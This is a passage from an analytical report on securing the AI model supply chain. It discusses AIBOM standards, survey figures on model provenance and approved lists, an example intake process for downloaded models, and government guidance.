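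TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* gives the list's seven groups: the AIBOM document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), from an American law firm, notes that identifiers, hashes, licences and dependencies come from ordinary SBOMs, while model lineage, training properties, the provenance and sensitivity of datasets, and protection against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) are specific to AI.

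Friedman and Leiserson count 48 fields in the G7 list and doubt that it works as a minimum, because none of them is mandatory. Two suppliers could both claim to follow it and send a customer quite different information. They also find fields such as "security controls" too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. These are fair criticisms of a list meant for automatic comparison. Friedman and Leiserson would prefer an open process with industry and researchers, led by an independent non-profit. They are not neutral about this alternative, since Friedman led the American government's earlier work on SBOMs and the Institute is a non-profit that convenes such groups.

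In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cyber-security agency ANSSI expects the G7 document to change as AI develops, so the list may change too.

In July 2026, a month after the memo, American agencies and their foreign partners replaced the general SBOM guidance of 2021 with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to a summary by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the new version covers AI software, and organisations should both produce and request SBOMs. Buyers can therefore cite official guidance when they ask an AI supplier for a list of software components. The G7's optional list is still the most detailed official one for models and training data.

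### What companies say they record

In Anaconda's April 2025 survey, 83% of respondents said their organisation tracked the origins and lineage of the foundation models it used (large general models on which others build), and 81% said it documented what its models depend on, including software packages, training datasets and settings.

Anaconda also reports that 62% have comprehensive documentation of model sources and versions. This is probably 62% of the respondents who track models, or about 51% of all respondents, because the summary explicitly uses that base. The main text is less clear and could mean 62% of all respondents.

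Either figure may be too high, because "comprehensive" is open to interpretation. Only 43% said they monitor the share of models with complete documentation, so some of those who call their records comprehensive have probably never measured how complete they are. Only 36% said business staff could look up a model's origin, components and limitations very effectively.

The 83% may also include companies that keep quite shallow records. A company that notes "based on Llama 3.1" can reasonably say it tracks where its model came from, even if two unknown parties modified the model before the company got it. In Ajibode and colleagues' small survey, fewer than a third of respondents who reuse models traced them further back than the immediate parent.

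### Full visibility and slow audits

Two results in JFrog's 2026 survey seem to conflict. Among respondents, 59% claimed full visibility into the provenance of software running in production, but 48% said their development teams needed a week or more per application to produce proof for a compliance audit.

JFrog's explanation is that the information exists but is scattered, so somebody has to collect it by hand. Other survey answers give this some support. Of the organisations that track who owns each application, only 3% record the owner in the code or file repository, while most use a separate system. Only 35% of all respondents automatically collect evidence throughout development. A company could therefore know who wrote the code, which tests it passed and where its components came from, but take two weeks to gather the proof because it is spread across four systems.

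However, the slow audits may come largely from companies that never claimed full visibility. JFrog does not publish the combined answers, but if everyone answered both questions, at least 7% of respondents (59 plus 48, minus 100) claimed full visibility and also needed a week or more. That is about one in eight of those who claimed full visibility. The overlap could be as high as 48% of respondents, or about four in five of those who claimed it.

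The questions also cover different things. JFrog's examples of audits were SOC 2, a standard for how service companies protect data, and HIPAA, an American law on health information. Such audits can require evidence about many matters besides the origin of software, such as staff access and privacy, so a company with perfect provenance records could still take weeks to produce it.

Some respondents probably overstated their visibility as well. Only 54% said they log metadata about how they build software packages, fewer than the 59% who claimed full visibility. At least 5% of respondents must therefore have claimed full visibility without logging this metadata, one of the basic records it requires. More respondents said they sign build metadata (63%) than said they log it, which suggests that some understood the questions differently from JFrog.

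None of these figures is specific to AI. A respondent could truthfully claim full visibility after recording that a model came from Hugging Face, without knowing who trained it or on what data.

### What scans of customers' systems found

Security companies that scan customers' systems can measure some of this directly. Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) uses AIBOMs that the company's tool generated for more than 500 customers in the last quarter of 2025. The tool lists AI components it finds in a customer's code repositories.

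Snyk found models at 360 customers. Only 165 of these, or 46%, also had a dataset in their AIBOM. Snyk concludes that even teams that deploy models largely fail to document the data behind them.

The finding shows that an AIBOM generated from code often has no information about training data, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for the gap. Snyk reports that 57% of the models were proprietary ones such as GPT-4, and a customer can't list training data that the producer keeps secret. Other customers may use an open model as they found it and have no data of their own to record. Some may document their datasets in a place that the tool did not scan.

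Snyk also reports the result as 0.46 datasets per model, which is a different measure from the share of customers. For example, ten models would average one dataset each even if one model had all ten datasets and the other nine had none. Snyk has probably described the same number in two ways, because 165 divided by 360 is 0.46. The share of customers is the safer figure because Snyk publishes the counts behind it.

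In the scans, an average repository contained 0.24 models and 0.68 AI components in total, including models, packages, tools and datasets. An inventory that listed only models would therefore miss almost two-thirds of the components. These averages work out to about 1.8 other components per model, though Snyk puts the number at two to three.

Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) draws on second-quarter 2026 data from more than 1,200 organisations that use the company's cloud-security product. Among organisations with AI packages, 60.8% had installed huggingface-hub, which downloads models from Hugging Face. The report did not measure AIBOMs or provenance records.

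Orca treats this as the share that bring files from Hugging Face into production, but an installed package may never have downloaded anything. The figure for Hugging Face's Transformers library is the same, probably because installing Transformers also installs huggingface-hub. Orca also says that most organisations keep better inventories of their Python packages than of their model weights. This is plausible, since tools for listing packages are older and more common, but Orca gives no figure for it.

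Automatic scans can also miss models. The ten most common models in Orca's data are all OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Orca acknowledges that Anthropic's Claude models are missing because customers reach them by routes that its measurement does not cover. Snyk found no models at 37% of its customers, although it detected AI tools or frameworks at about half of those. In JFrog's survey, only 4% of respondents said they used no models. The samples differ, but a code scanner could easily miss a model that an application reaches through an outside service or whose name is stored outside the code.

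### How far these customers represent other organisations

Neither group of customers is a random sample. Snyk's figures come from companies that chose to scan their systems for AI, so these companies probably use more AI than most. They are also much larger than a typical business, with more than 250,000 developers between them, or several hundred each on average. Orca's customers all run systems in the cloud, and its data covers only production environments, so it would not include a model on a researcher's laptop or on a company's own servers.

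Figures for AI use are likely to be too high for organisations in general. Figures for missing records could be too low, because companies that pay for security products probably keep better records than those that don't. This is less certain, because large companies with many models also have more to keep track of. Both sponsors sell fixes for the gaps they report. The data is most useful as evidence that incomplete records are common even among companies that spend money on security.

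### Why suppliers do not provide AIBOMs and buyers do not ask

According to Friedman and Leiserson, suppliers and buyers are each waiting for the other. A buyer who wants an AIBOM has no agreed list of contents to put in a contract. A supplier that gets no clear request has little reason to collect the information, and if it does, it might spend money on fields no customer wants. Toolmakers don't know which features to build, and without tools the work stays manual and expensive, which gives suppliers another reason to avoid it.

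Requiring AIBOMs immediately could make this worse. If every customer wrote its own list, a supplier would have to present similar data in many different ways, and each customer would need its own system to read it. Friedman and Leiserson expect that industry would then fight the requirement instead of helping to agree on a standard. But waiting for agreement first could delay AIBOMs for years, since discussions can drag on without a deadline or a paying customer.

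They therefore propose doing both in stages. Governments and large buyers would first require suppliers to keep internal records of their models, data and software, and to answer questions about them. The payment-card industry similarly requires an inventory of software components without prescribing its format. Meanwhile, a working group would agree on the contents of an AIBOM. The memo's sample legislation allows 540 days for this and another 180 to write the result into purchasing rules, so the requirement would take about two years to reach contracts.

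The memo acknowledges that, in the first stage, customers would not see the records and would have to trust the supplier's word that they exist. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that laws against false claims, contract law and outside certification would discourage lying.

Their account of the deadlock is plausible, but they offer no survey of suppliers or buyers to support it. It also explains some gaps better than others. An agreed standard would help suppliers that are willing to share information but unsure what to send, though it would not persuade producers that regard their training data as a trade secret. Those producers would probably issue a standard AIBOM with the most important fields marked "withheld". Buyers could at least compare how much suppliers withhold, and some might choose one that withholds less.

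There are signs that organizations are adopting AIBOMs even though they aren't required to. Several companies sell AIBOM tools, and at least two open-source projects offer them. More than one major contractor also reportedly claims to produce AIBOMs internally, possibly because it expects government rules.

### Does a list help if nobody checks it?

An AIBOM lists what a model contains but does not stop a malicious model from running. Friedman and Leiserson write that AIBOMs alone do not "significantly improve customer supply chain security", conceding part of the objection that such records are only paperwork.

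Orca's data supports the sceptic. Of the 104,390 alerts its scanner had raised about flaws in AI packages with an available fix, 104,284 (99.9%) were still open. That share may exaggerate the neglect, since Orca does not explain whether an alert stays in the count after somebody installs the fix. But the scan also found that 46.9% of organisations with AI packages still had a NumPy flaw five years after it became public in 2021, even though they had a product that could alert them to it.

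Companies are sometimes right to ignore an alert. The NumPy flaw has only a medium severity rating, and JFrog's researchers found that 66% of the software flaws they analysed were rarely exploitable in practice. Even so, knowing about a component does not ensure that a company will replace it.

The objection is weaker once an attack is under way, because a company can search an SBOM that nobody has read. When the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared in March 2026, every company that used AI software needed to know whether it had installed 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Asking developers would have been unreliable, since LiteLLM is often installed with another package. A company with up-to-date SBOMs could search for the two version numbers, then replace the passwords and keys on the affected machines before the thieves used them.

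Records of models would help in the same way. The attacker behind the Mir2k models added the dangerous chat templates only on 26 November 2026, so a company that had recorded the commit hash of its copy could tell which version it had. If a popular model turned out to contain a backdoor, a company could use the lineage field to find the copies fine-tuned from it, which have different names and hashes. A company that recorded only the names of its models would miss them.

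This benefit depends on the list being accurate, and people are unlikely to notice errors in a list they don't use. Generating the list automatically with each new version of the software, as scanners like Snyk's can, prevents many of these errors for the company's own code. A supplier's list is harder to check. The customer can compare hashes if it receives the model's files, but not if it uses the model over the internet, where the supplier could change the model without updating the list. An AIBOM can still help in a dispute. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a difference between the list and the product could itself be a breach of contract, and signing the list would show who made the claim.

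Even an accurate AIBOM has limited value for AI agents. It describes what the developer built, but a running agent can connect to tools and data sources, such as outside services and web pages, that nobody knew about when the AIBOM was written. Investigating an incident that involves one of these requires logs of what the agent did.

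## Controlling which models enter an organisation

A company uses an intake process to decide which models to adopt, and an AIBOM to list the ones it already has. Every control described so far misses some attacks, so a careful intake process combines several. The order of the controls also matters, because some steps have to open the files and others have to examine the version the company will run.

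### The intake process

| Step | What happens | Main threat it addresses | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A developer names the model, its version and its purpose | Models that nobody responsible for security knows about | A form and a wait |
| Publisher and licence check | A reviewer confirms who controls the account and reads the licence | Lookalike repositories and legal claims | Good models from unknown individuals may be off limits |
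| Scan | Software inspects every file, including scripts and templates | Code that runs on loading | Delays while somebody investigates false alarms |
| Conversion | An isolated machine rewrites pickle weights as safetensors | Function calls that the scanner missed | Some models fail to convert |
| Test | Staff run the model on the company's own examples | Poor results and visible misbehaviour | Time to prepare the examples |
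| Approval | A named person accepts the remaining risk for a stated use | Use in a setting that nobody assessed | A new use needs a new approval |
| Internal registry | The company stores the tested files on its own server | Reused account names, and a breach or outage of the hub | Storage, and slower access to new releases |
| Exact version | Programs request the model by its hash | Replacement of the approved files | Fixes arrive only when somebody requests them |
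| Restricted loading | The model runs without internet access and with few credentials | Theft by code that the other steps missed | Extra set-up, and some features stop working |

The publisher check comes early because it takes little effort, and rejecting a model at that point avoids all the later work. The check doesn't protect against stolen access tokens. In 2025, JFrog found 524 Hugging Face tokens that people had left in public software packages, and 454 still worked.

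Scanning has to come before conversion, because the conversion software loads the pickle file and could run any code in it. The machine that does the conversion should therefore have no credentials or network connection, and should use PyTorch's restricted loader. The producer's signature doesn't cover the converted file, so the company has to verify the signature on the original first, and can then sign its converted copy.

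Staff test the converted model rather than the original because they will use the converted files. Testing can show that a model performs its task poorly or tries to connect to an outside address, but it will probably miss a backdoor. Restricted loading limits the damage from hostile code that gets through, but not the harm from a backdoored model's wrong answers.

Requesting an exact version means that every update has to go through the process again. For updates to ordinary software packages, 29% of respondents to JFrog's 2026 survey had a person review each one, 26% installed them automatically if scans found nothing, and 21% kept a strict list of approved versions. Automatic updating is risky for models even when scans find nothing, because the weights may have changed in ways that no file scanner can assess.

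Developers mostly notice the wait for approval. In JFrog's 2026 survey, 23% of respondents said that approval of a new package took two weeks or longer, down from 41% in the previous edition. JFrog suggests that automation explains the improvement. It also notes that a wait of several days can be useful, for the same reason as a cooldown. Vetting outside components also takes up reviewers' time, and 53% of respondents named it among their teams' most time-consuming security tasks. These figures cover packages, and approving a model could easily take longer because it also needs conversion and testing.

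A company doesn't need all nine steps for every model. A researcher who tries a model for an afternoon on an isolated machine, with no confidential data, could reasonably skip most of them. The full process makes sense before the company puts a model on a shared server or in a product.

### A request for a compressed model

Suppose a developer wants a language model to summarise repair reports on an ordinary server. She finds a GGUF file on Hugging Face, compressed to four bits per weight, with 60,000 downloads. The account that uploaded it is two months old and doesn't name its owner. The model card describes the file as a quantised copy of a well-known producer's model and lists a licence that permits commercial use.

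The reviewer cannot find out who controls the account. He ignores the download count and checks the licence on the original producer's page instead of relying on the model card. The licence allows commercial use and compressed copies.

The scan finds no program attached to the file, and the chat template is identical to the original's. These checks rule out the methods behind the malicious GGUF models of November 2026, but they don't show whether the weights were altered. Quantising the original and comparing the two files would not show this either, because the model card does not give the quantisation settings.

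The reviewer rejects the file but looks for another way to meet the developer's need. If the producer has published its own four-bit copy, the company can use that. If not, an engineer downloads the original safetensors weights from the producer's account, specifying the commit hash, and verifies the signature if there is one. The engineer quantises the model and records the settings. The developer tries the new copy on a few hundred old reports, and her manager approves it for internal summaries only. The approved copy goes into the registry, and the server loads it by its hash, without internet access.

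The developer might wait two days for a model she could have downloaded in minutes, and the company's copy may perform slightly differently from the popular copy. In return, the company has to trust only the producer, not the unknown account.

The decision would be harder if the stranger had also fine-tuned the model, because the company couldn't recreate the fine-tuning without the training data. The company could fine-tune the original on its own reports, choose another model, or allow the file only for an isolated experiment. Some companies might accept a stranger's weights in a tool that drafts summaries for a person to check. Those weights would be a poor choice for an agent that can run commands, because one hidden instruction could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

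### Policies, approved lists and enforcement

A written policy sets out which models staff may use and how to request others. An approved list names the permitted models, ideally with their exact versions. Technical enforcement blocks the download of unapproved models or stops them from loading. An approved list that developers can bypass is in effect a policy, because it affects only people who consult it and choose to comply.

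A company can enforce its list in several places:

- A firewall can block public hubs, which leaves the internal registry as the normal source of models.
- The build process can reject an application that refers to a model outside the registry.
- A production server can compute a model's hash before loading it and refuse any model that is not on the list.

The firewall doesn't stop a model that arrives inside a container image or through a cloud provider's catalogue. The build check comes too late if a developer has already loaded a malicious pickle file on a laptop. The server's check protects only that server. A company can find gaps in its controls by trying to fetch a harmless unapproved model from a laptop, a build machine and a production server.

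Surveys suggest that many companies have rules but leave a way around them. In the 2025 edition of its survey, JFrog found that 71% of respondents' organisations let developers download packages or other components directly from the internet. Yet 72% said they used an automated process to track and enforce restrictions on such downloads, and 52% reported both. JFrog suggests that the automated checks may run later, when the company builds or audits the software. Later checks can be adequate for a library with a known flaw, which the company can replace before release, but they are much less adequate for a pickle file, which can run hostile code the first time a developer opens it.

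JFrog changed the question for 2026 and let respondents choose several answers. A central network proxy or firewall was the most common control on outside components, at 59%, while 51% of respondents kept a list of approved components, 34% had a recommended policy and 6% had no controls. JFrog describes the 34% as relying on developers to govern themselves without enforcement, but the answers add up to 239%, so many of these companies probably have a firewall or an approval process too.

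A smaller 2024 survey by JFrog and InformationWeek, which covered AI more directly, found that at 58% of companies, respondents reported no policy on developers' use of open-source AI models or components, or did not know of one. It also found that 68% of companies had no way to enforce rules on AI components or depended on manual review. The 68% combines two different situations, since a slow manual review can still keep a model out if developers have no other way to bring it in.

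### JFrog's figures on approved lists

JFrog's surveys contain the most direct figures on control over models. In the 2025 edition, JFrog asked, "How do you govern ML model artifact usage within your development organization?", and it used nearly the same wording in 2026. JFrog calls a list of approved models a "certified list".

| Answer | 2025 edition (late 2024) | 2026 edition (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|
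| Automated approved list | 57% | 55% |
| Approved list maintained by hand | 37% | 41% |
| Anyone can use anything | 4% | 3% |
| Other | 1% | 1% |
| Either kind of list | 94% | 96% |

The 37% is a share of all respondents, although JFrog's press release describes it as a share of the 94% who had lists. The full report says that 37% of professionals govern models this way, and the 37% and 57% add up to the 94%. About 40% of companies with a list therefore maintained it by hand.

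The share of respondents claiming certified governance of models rose slightly in JFrog's 2026 report, but the safest reading is that little had changed since the previous edition. JFrog's headline figure is 97%, although its chart supports only 96%, and it takes the rise as a sign that governance is maturing. The whole rise came from lists that people maintain by hand, while the share with automated lists fell by two points. Both changes are small, and the mix of countries changed between the surveys.

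It is also unclear whether "automated" means that software blocks every model not on the list, or only that it adds models to the list once they pass a scan. A company that keeps its list by hand can also enforce it with a firewall. The 55% therefore does not measure how many companies technically enforce their lists.

In the 2026 survey, JFrog also asked how organisations control the tools that developers connect to their code, such as AI coding assistants. Unlike the question about models, this one had separate answers for keeping a list of approved tools and for blocking unapproved ones. 43% had a list and enforced their policies as needed, while 39% used automated controls to detect and block unapproved tools. If JFrog had offered the same choice for models, the share claiming to block unapproved models might have been well below 55%.

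The 97% also includes companies with little need for model files. Of the respondents, 53% mainly host models themselves and 43% mainly use commercial models over the internet. For a company in the second group, an "approved list" may be a list of permitted services such as ChatGPT, which could be effective without anyone checking a downloaded file.

In the 2025 edition of the survey, 47% of respondents said they hosted open-source models, and 16% said they both hosted them and maintained their approved lists by hand. About a third of the companies hosting open models therefore maintained their lists by hand, roughly the same share as in the whole sample. Companies with more exposure to public hubs were apparently not much more likely to have automated their lists.

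### What the 495 malicious models show

JFrog's *The Governance Gap Between Your Policy and Your Pipeline* (2026) contrasts the 97% figure with the company's discovery of 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, as an example of companies overestimating their security. It adds that nearly one in five organisations mainly use open models from such hubs.

The 495 models are evidence of danger on Hugging Face, but not that customers' controls failed. JFrog would have found the same models even if every company in its survey had perfect controls, because a company's approved list does not remove anything from Hugging Face. To show a failure, JFrog would need to know how often companies with approved lists approved, downloaded or ran one of these models. JFrog's full report says only that a list would have given no protection if it had included the models before anyone discovered what they did.

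JFrog may be able to investigate this by comparing the hashes of the malicious models with those of the Hugging Face files its customers store on its cloud platform. A match would show that the model had got past whatever control the customer had at that point, though not that anyone had loaded it. Finding no matches would be mildly reassuring, but the comparison would not cover developers who download directly from the hub.

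JFrog's argument is sounder where it says that a list nobody scans for malicious content is "a list of names", which is true of any list that approves a model without checking its files. The 2026 survey does not show how common such lists are. In the previous edition, 79% of respondents said they had some mechanism for scanning model files for vulnerabilities or malicious models. In HiddenLayer's survey, a much lower 49% said they scan public models before deployment, perhaps because a company can own a scanner without using it on every model. Even the lower figure suggests that many approved lists involve some scanning.

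The 2026 survey has a similar figure of 78%, but for checks on what goes into and comes out of a running AI service, such as hostile prompts and leaked data. It is not an update of the earlier figure, because a company could have such checks and never scan a model file.

Most companies in the 2025 edition allowed direct downloads, and the question about lists did not cover whether anyone could bypass them. These are better reasons to doubt the 97% than the number of malicious models.

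### The World Economic Forum's figures on AI tools

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports faster progress, with the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rising from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Unlike JFrog and HiddenLayer, the Forum does not sell scanners or registries, so it has less to gain from a particular result.

The question was whether an organisation has a process "to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". The wording was probably much the same in both years, because Arab News' *66% of organizations expect AI to have major cybersecurity impact in 2025* (2025) described the original 37% in almost identical terms. But "AI tools" covers much more than models. A company could answer yes if it reads a chatbot supplier's privacy terms before buying a subscription, or if it tests AI-based antivirus software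 but lets its developers download any model they like.

The samples differ considerably. The 37% comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which surveyed 321 qualified participants from 57 countries in September and October 2024. The later survey had 804 participants from 99 countries, who answered between late August and the start of October 2025. If the samples were random, the margin of error for the change would be about six points, so chance alone would not explain a rise of 27 points. A different mix of respondents could explain part of it. The later survey included executives, public-sector security leaders, academics and people from civil society, and the Forum does not break down the rise by type of organisation.

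Some of the increase is probably real, since companies had another year to notice that staff were using AI and to write rules for it. This does not mean that controls on downloaded models improved at the same rate. JFrog's figures for approved lists hardly moved over a similar period, though they were already too high to rise much.

The Forum also separates the 64% into 40% who review their AI tools periodically and 24% who assess them only once. For downloaded models, the value of a single assessment depends on whether the company keeps the exact files it assessed. A company that checked the chat template of one of the Mir2k models in early November 2026, but downloaded the latest version each time it started a server, would have received the malicious template later that month. If it had stored a copy instead, it would have kept the harmless template, but it would also have kept the hidden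 program until a later review found it.

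## Why known controls are not applied

Some controls on models take little money or effort. ModelScan is open source, and pinning a model to a commit hash takes a few extra characters of code. Yet about half the companies in HiddenLayer's 2025 survey did not scan public models, and the common loading patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found in public code included no hash check. Explanations given in surveys include disputes over responsibility, fragmented tools and more pressing concerns. Surveys rarely test whether companies with these problems apply fewer controls, so other explanations are often just as plausible.

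### Disputes over responsibility

In its 2025 survey, HiddenLayer found that 76% of organisations were debating internally which teams should control AI security. In its 2026 survey, 73% reported conflict over ownership. The difference is well within sampling error, so the problem was probably about as common as before.

A model can go unchecked when teams have not agreed who should check it. Data scientists may choose the model, developers may build it into an application, and security staff may hear of it only shortly before release. Each group can assume that another has checked the files. A scanner's alert is also of little use if the person who receives it has no authority to stop the release.

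However, HiddenLayer's own figures show that companies can argue about ownership and still apply controls. In its survey, 76% of respondents said their organisations had this debate and 49% said they scanned public models. If all 250 respondents answered both questions, at least 25% worked at organisations that did both, which is about half of those that scanned. Some of the arguments may come from growing interest in AI security. In the same survey, 96% of organisations were increasing their AI security budgets, which gives teams a reason to compete for control.

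Surveys also differ on who leads AI security. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report* describes a 2025 survey by the security company Acuvity. Chief information officers led AI security at 29% of companies, chief data officers at 17% and infrastructure teams at 15%. Chief information security officers (CISOs), who usually lead on security, came fourth at 14.5%. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that security teams lead AI protection at 53% of organisations.

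Both results could be accurate, because a chief information officer can be formally responsible while the security team does the daily work. Also, the Alliance's 300 respondents were IT and security professionals, who may know more about their own team's work than about other teams' work.

The Alliance argues that governance is the deciding factor. Among organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 46% reported early use of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing a policy. These figures do not show that a policy causes a company to secure its models, because using agents early is not a security control. Large companies with experienced staff may also be more likely both to write policies and to try agents.

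Few companies have specialists for this work. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* describes a 2025 survey by the technology company SandboxAQ, in which 10% of companies had a dedicated AI security team. Most of the others left the work to their ordinary IT or security staff. This is reasonable for a company that downloads a few models a year, if one of those people has the time to check the models and the authority to reject them.

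### Tools, skills and delays

In Anaconda's April 2025 survey, 25% of respondents described their AI toolchain (the programs they use to develop and run models) as highly unified, 43% as somewhat unified, 25% as fragmented across teams and 5% as highly fragmented. Anaconda argues that fragmentation undermines governance. For example, a data scientist can build a model in a separate environment that the security team doesn't see until deployment.

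A fragmented toolchain can make it harder to apply security controls consistently. Of the respondents, 30% had one, but only 17% named it as one of their biggest challenges in applying controls consistently. More named keeping up with new threats (51%) or balancing speed with security (39%). A company can also control its models without unifying all its tools, as long as every team has to get its models from the same internal registry.

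A quarter of respondents said data science teams resisted security measures. Anaconda treats this partly as a cultural problem, but the measures themselves may be at fault. Data scientists have good reason to complain if they have to wait while somebody investigates each of PickleScan's many false alarms. The answer may also depend on who gave it, since a security manager might call something resistance that a data scientist considers a fair objection to a bad tool.

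Anaconda also reports that 67% of organisations had delayed AI deployments because of security concerns, and 14% said security significantly slowed their progress. These figures are better evidence that controls slow deployment than that controls are missing. A company that holds back a release because a scan found a flaw has applied the control successfully, and one that checks nothing would have no such delays to report.

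The time security controls take may still discourage other companies. More than 80% of teams spent over a tenth of their AI development time on dependency conflicts or security issues, and more than 40% spent over a quarter. Security rules account for only part of this time. A dependency conflict occurs when two packages need incompatible versions of a third, and would take time to fix even at a company with no security rules.

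Lack of skill is harder to measure. At a workshop that Plexal and GCSCC held in September 2025, participants said that several leaders were unaware of AI-specific risks and that teams struggled to assess threats. In Anaconda's survey, 80% of respondents felt confident that they could fix vulnerabilities, but in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 73% were neutral or lacked confidence in their organisation's ability to carry out an AI security strategy. The results may differ because replacing a faulty package is familiar work, while few people have experience of securing a model.

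Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. In SandboxAQ's survey, 85% of organisations planned to spend more on AI security within one to two years, and a quarter planned a significant increase. These are only plans, and an increase can be small if a company has spent almost nothing so far.

Security spending may be harder to justify for models in particular. In Anaconda's survey, 19% of respondents struggled to measure or explain the return on AI governance, and another 5% did not try. Malicious models are so rare that a scanner may find none for years, and its owner can't tell whether it missed them or there were none to find.

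### Neglect or a fair ranking of risks

The Cloud Security Alliance asked respondents for their top security concern about AI in a survey that Google sponsored and helped to write. Data exposure came first (52%), followed by regulatory compliance (16%), compromised model integrity (12%) and data poisoning (10%). The Alliance concludes that many organisations treat AI security as an extension of their existing privacy rules and overlook threats specific to AI.

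The answers do not establish this. The percentages add up to 90%, which suggests each respondent could choose only one concern. A respondent who worried a great deal about poisoned models, but slightly more about leaked customer records, would then count only towards data exposure.

There are also good reasons to put data exposure first. An employee can cause it without any attacker by pasting a confidential document into a chatbot. It can happen at any company that uses AI, whereas a malicious model file threatens mainly companies that download models. Respondents most often used GPT (70%), Gemini (48%), Claude (29%) and Llama (20%), and Llama is the only one of these that companies usually download. Many respondents may therefore have had no model weights to protect.

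The categories also overlap. Most of the malicious models described earlier were built to steal passwords or give an attacker access to a computer. A respondent who fears that a downloaded model will leak customer data could reasonably choose the data exposure category, even though the control they need is a scanner or a restricted loader.

The best argument that companies neglect model security is that they may not see the harm. People often discover leaked documents, but a backdoor may never cause a visible incident. With few confirmed victims, the risk could look smaller than it is. This argument is limited because it would also justify worrying about almost any threat that nobody can detect.

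Whether a control is worth buying depends on how much loss it prevents and what it costs, so even a correct ranking of concerns is not enough to decide which controls to buy. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Leak by staff | Malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 30% | 1% |
| Cost if it happens | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Control | Staff training | Scanning and restricted loading |
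| Share of the loss prevented | 20% | 80% |
| Loss prevented per year | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Cost of the control per year | $10,000 | $2,000 |

This company is right to worry more about leaks, but it would gain more from checking its models. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, however, checking would prevent a loss of only $1,600, less than the $2,000 it costs. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this chance for an ordinary company. Controls that cost almost nothing, such as leaving PyTorch's restricted loader switched on, are worthwhile even if attacks are very rare.

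In Acuvity's survey, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive, 31% of organisations chose AI supply chain security as their main investment for the next 12 months, more than chose any other category. The risks they most often had in mind were in datasets, connections to outside services and AI features embedded in other products. Only 12% named model provenance as a weak point, while 38% considered AI most vulnerable when it is running. The 31% therefore does not measure planned spending on scanning or signing, and it fits quite well with the Alliance's finding that companies worry most about their data.

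SandboxAQ found that 28% of organisations had conducted a full, AI-specific security assessment, although 79% used AI in production. The survey had just over 100 respondents, so the margin of error would be about nine points even if the sample were random. The 28% is much lower than the World Economic Forum's 64% for organisations that assess AI tools before deployment, probably because a full, AI-specific assessment is a higher standard. BetaNews does not give a separate figure for companies that run downloaded models, which probably need such an assessment, whereas companies that only subscribe to a chatbot may not.

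### What buyers cannot get from suppliers

A company that wants to check a model may be unable to get the information it needs. Plexal and GCSCC identify eleven "grey zones" in the AI supply chain where control or accountability is divided or unclear, including pre-trained models, models offered as an online service, outsourced data labelling and plug-ins for AI agents. The user of a pre-trained model, for example, takes on behaviour that someone else produced, without fully understanding or controlling it.

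Participants in the study also struggled to get assurance from suppliers, partly because there are no agreed measures of how secure an AI service is. A contract can require "appropriate security", but without such measures the two sides may disagree about whether the supplier has provided it. Plexal and GCSCC conclude that suppliers and users currently share little responsibility for risk. Their evidence is a workshop with 17 participants and a similarly small survey, so it is more useful for describing the problem than for estimating how common it is.

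The buyer's position also depends on whether it has a contract with the company that made the model. Schnurr examines this in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe.

| How the buyer gets the model | With whom the buyer has a contract | What the buyer may still be unable to get |
|---|---|---|
| Download from an anonymous account on a hub | Nobody the buyer can identify, although a licence may apply | Any promise about the training data or future fixes |
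| Access through a cloud platform | The cloud provider | Information that only the model's maker has |
| A product built on another company's model | The product's seller | Details that the maker never gave the seller |
| Direct purchase from the maker | The maker | Whatever the maker protects as a trade secret |

Schnurr cites Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT models, as one example of a product built on another company's model. The seller of such a product may not have full information about the model. AI agents add to the problem because they can call a search engine while running, and the search company may not know that its service has become part of someone else's AI system. Getting a written agreement from every such service would be very difficult.

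Buyers have some power if they can switch vendors. In Plexal and GCSCC's survey, five respondents (28%) said their organisation had done so because of problems with trust or compliance. But switching helps only if a competitor discloses more, and suppliers of the most capable models often keep the same kinds of information secret.

Schnurr also warns that suppliers who consider their duty to share information excessive or unclear may refuse to supply companies in sensitive fields such as medicine, where AI could be especially valuable. This risk is plausible, but the paper gives no example of it happening. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, and large suppliers would benefit from limits on such duties.

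### What governments recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber-security agency, published guidance on the AI supply chain on 16 October 2025. The original version of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) recommended file formats that cannot run code, PyTorch's restricted loading, reputable sources, and checks of hashes and signatures. It also advised organisations to put security requirements in their contracts. It described AIBOMs only as an emerging tool that might help in future.

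On 5 March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published a revised version of its guidance with partners from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes, which expanded the original. Under the revised guidance, organisations should now require and maintain an AIBOM or equivalent record, keep a registry of the exact model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and quarantine outside data until they have tested it. Suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them.

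The revised guidance suggests contract terms such as audit rights, limits on using the customer's data for training and a clear division of responsibility. A large customer may be able to negotiate these, but a small company that accepts a cloud provider's standard terms probably can't. A developer who downloads a file from an anonymous account has no one to negotiate with.

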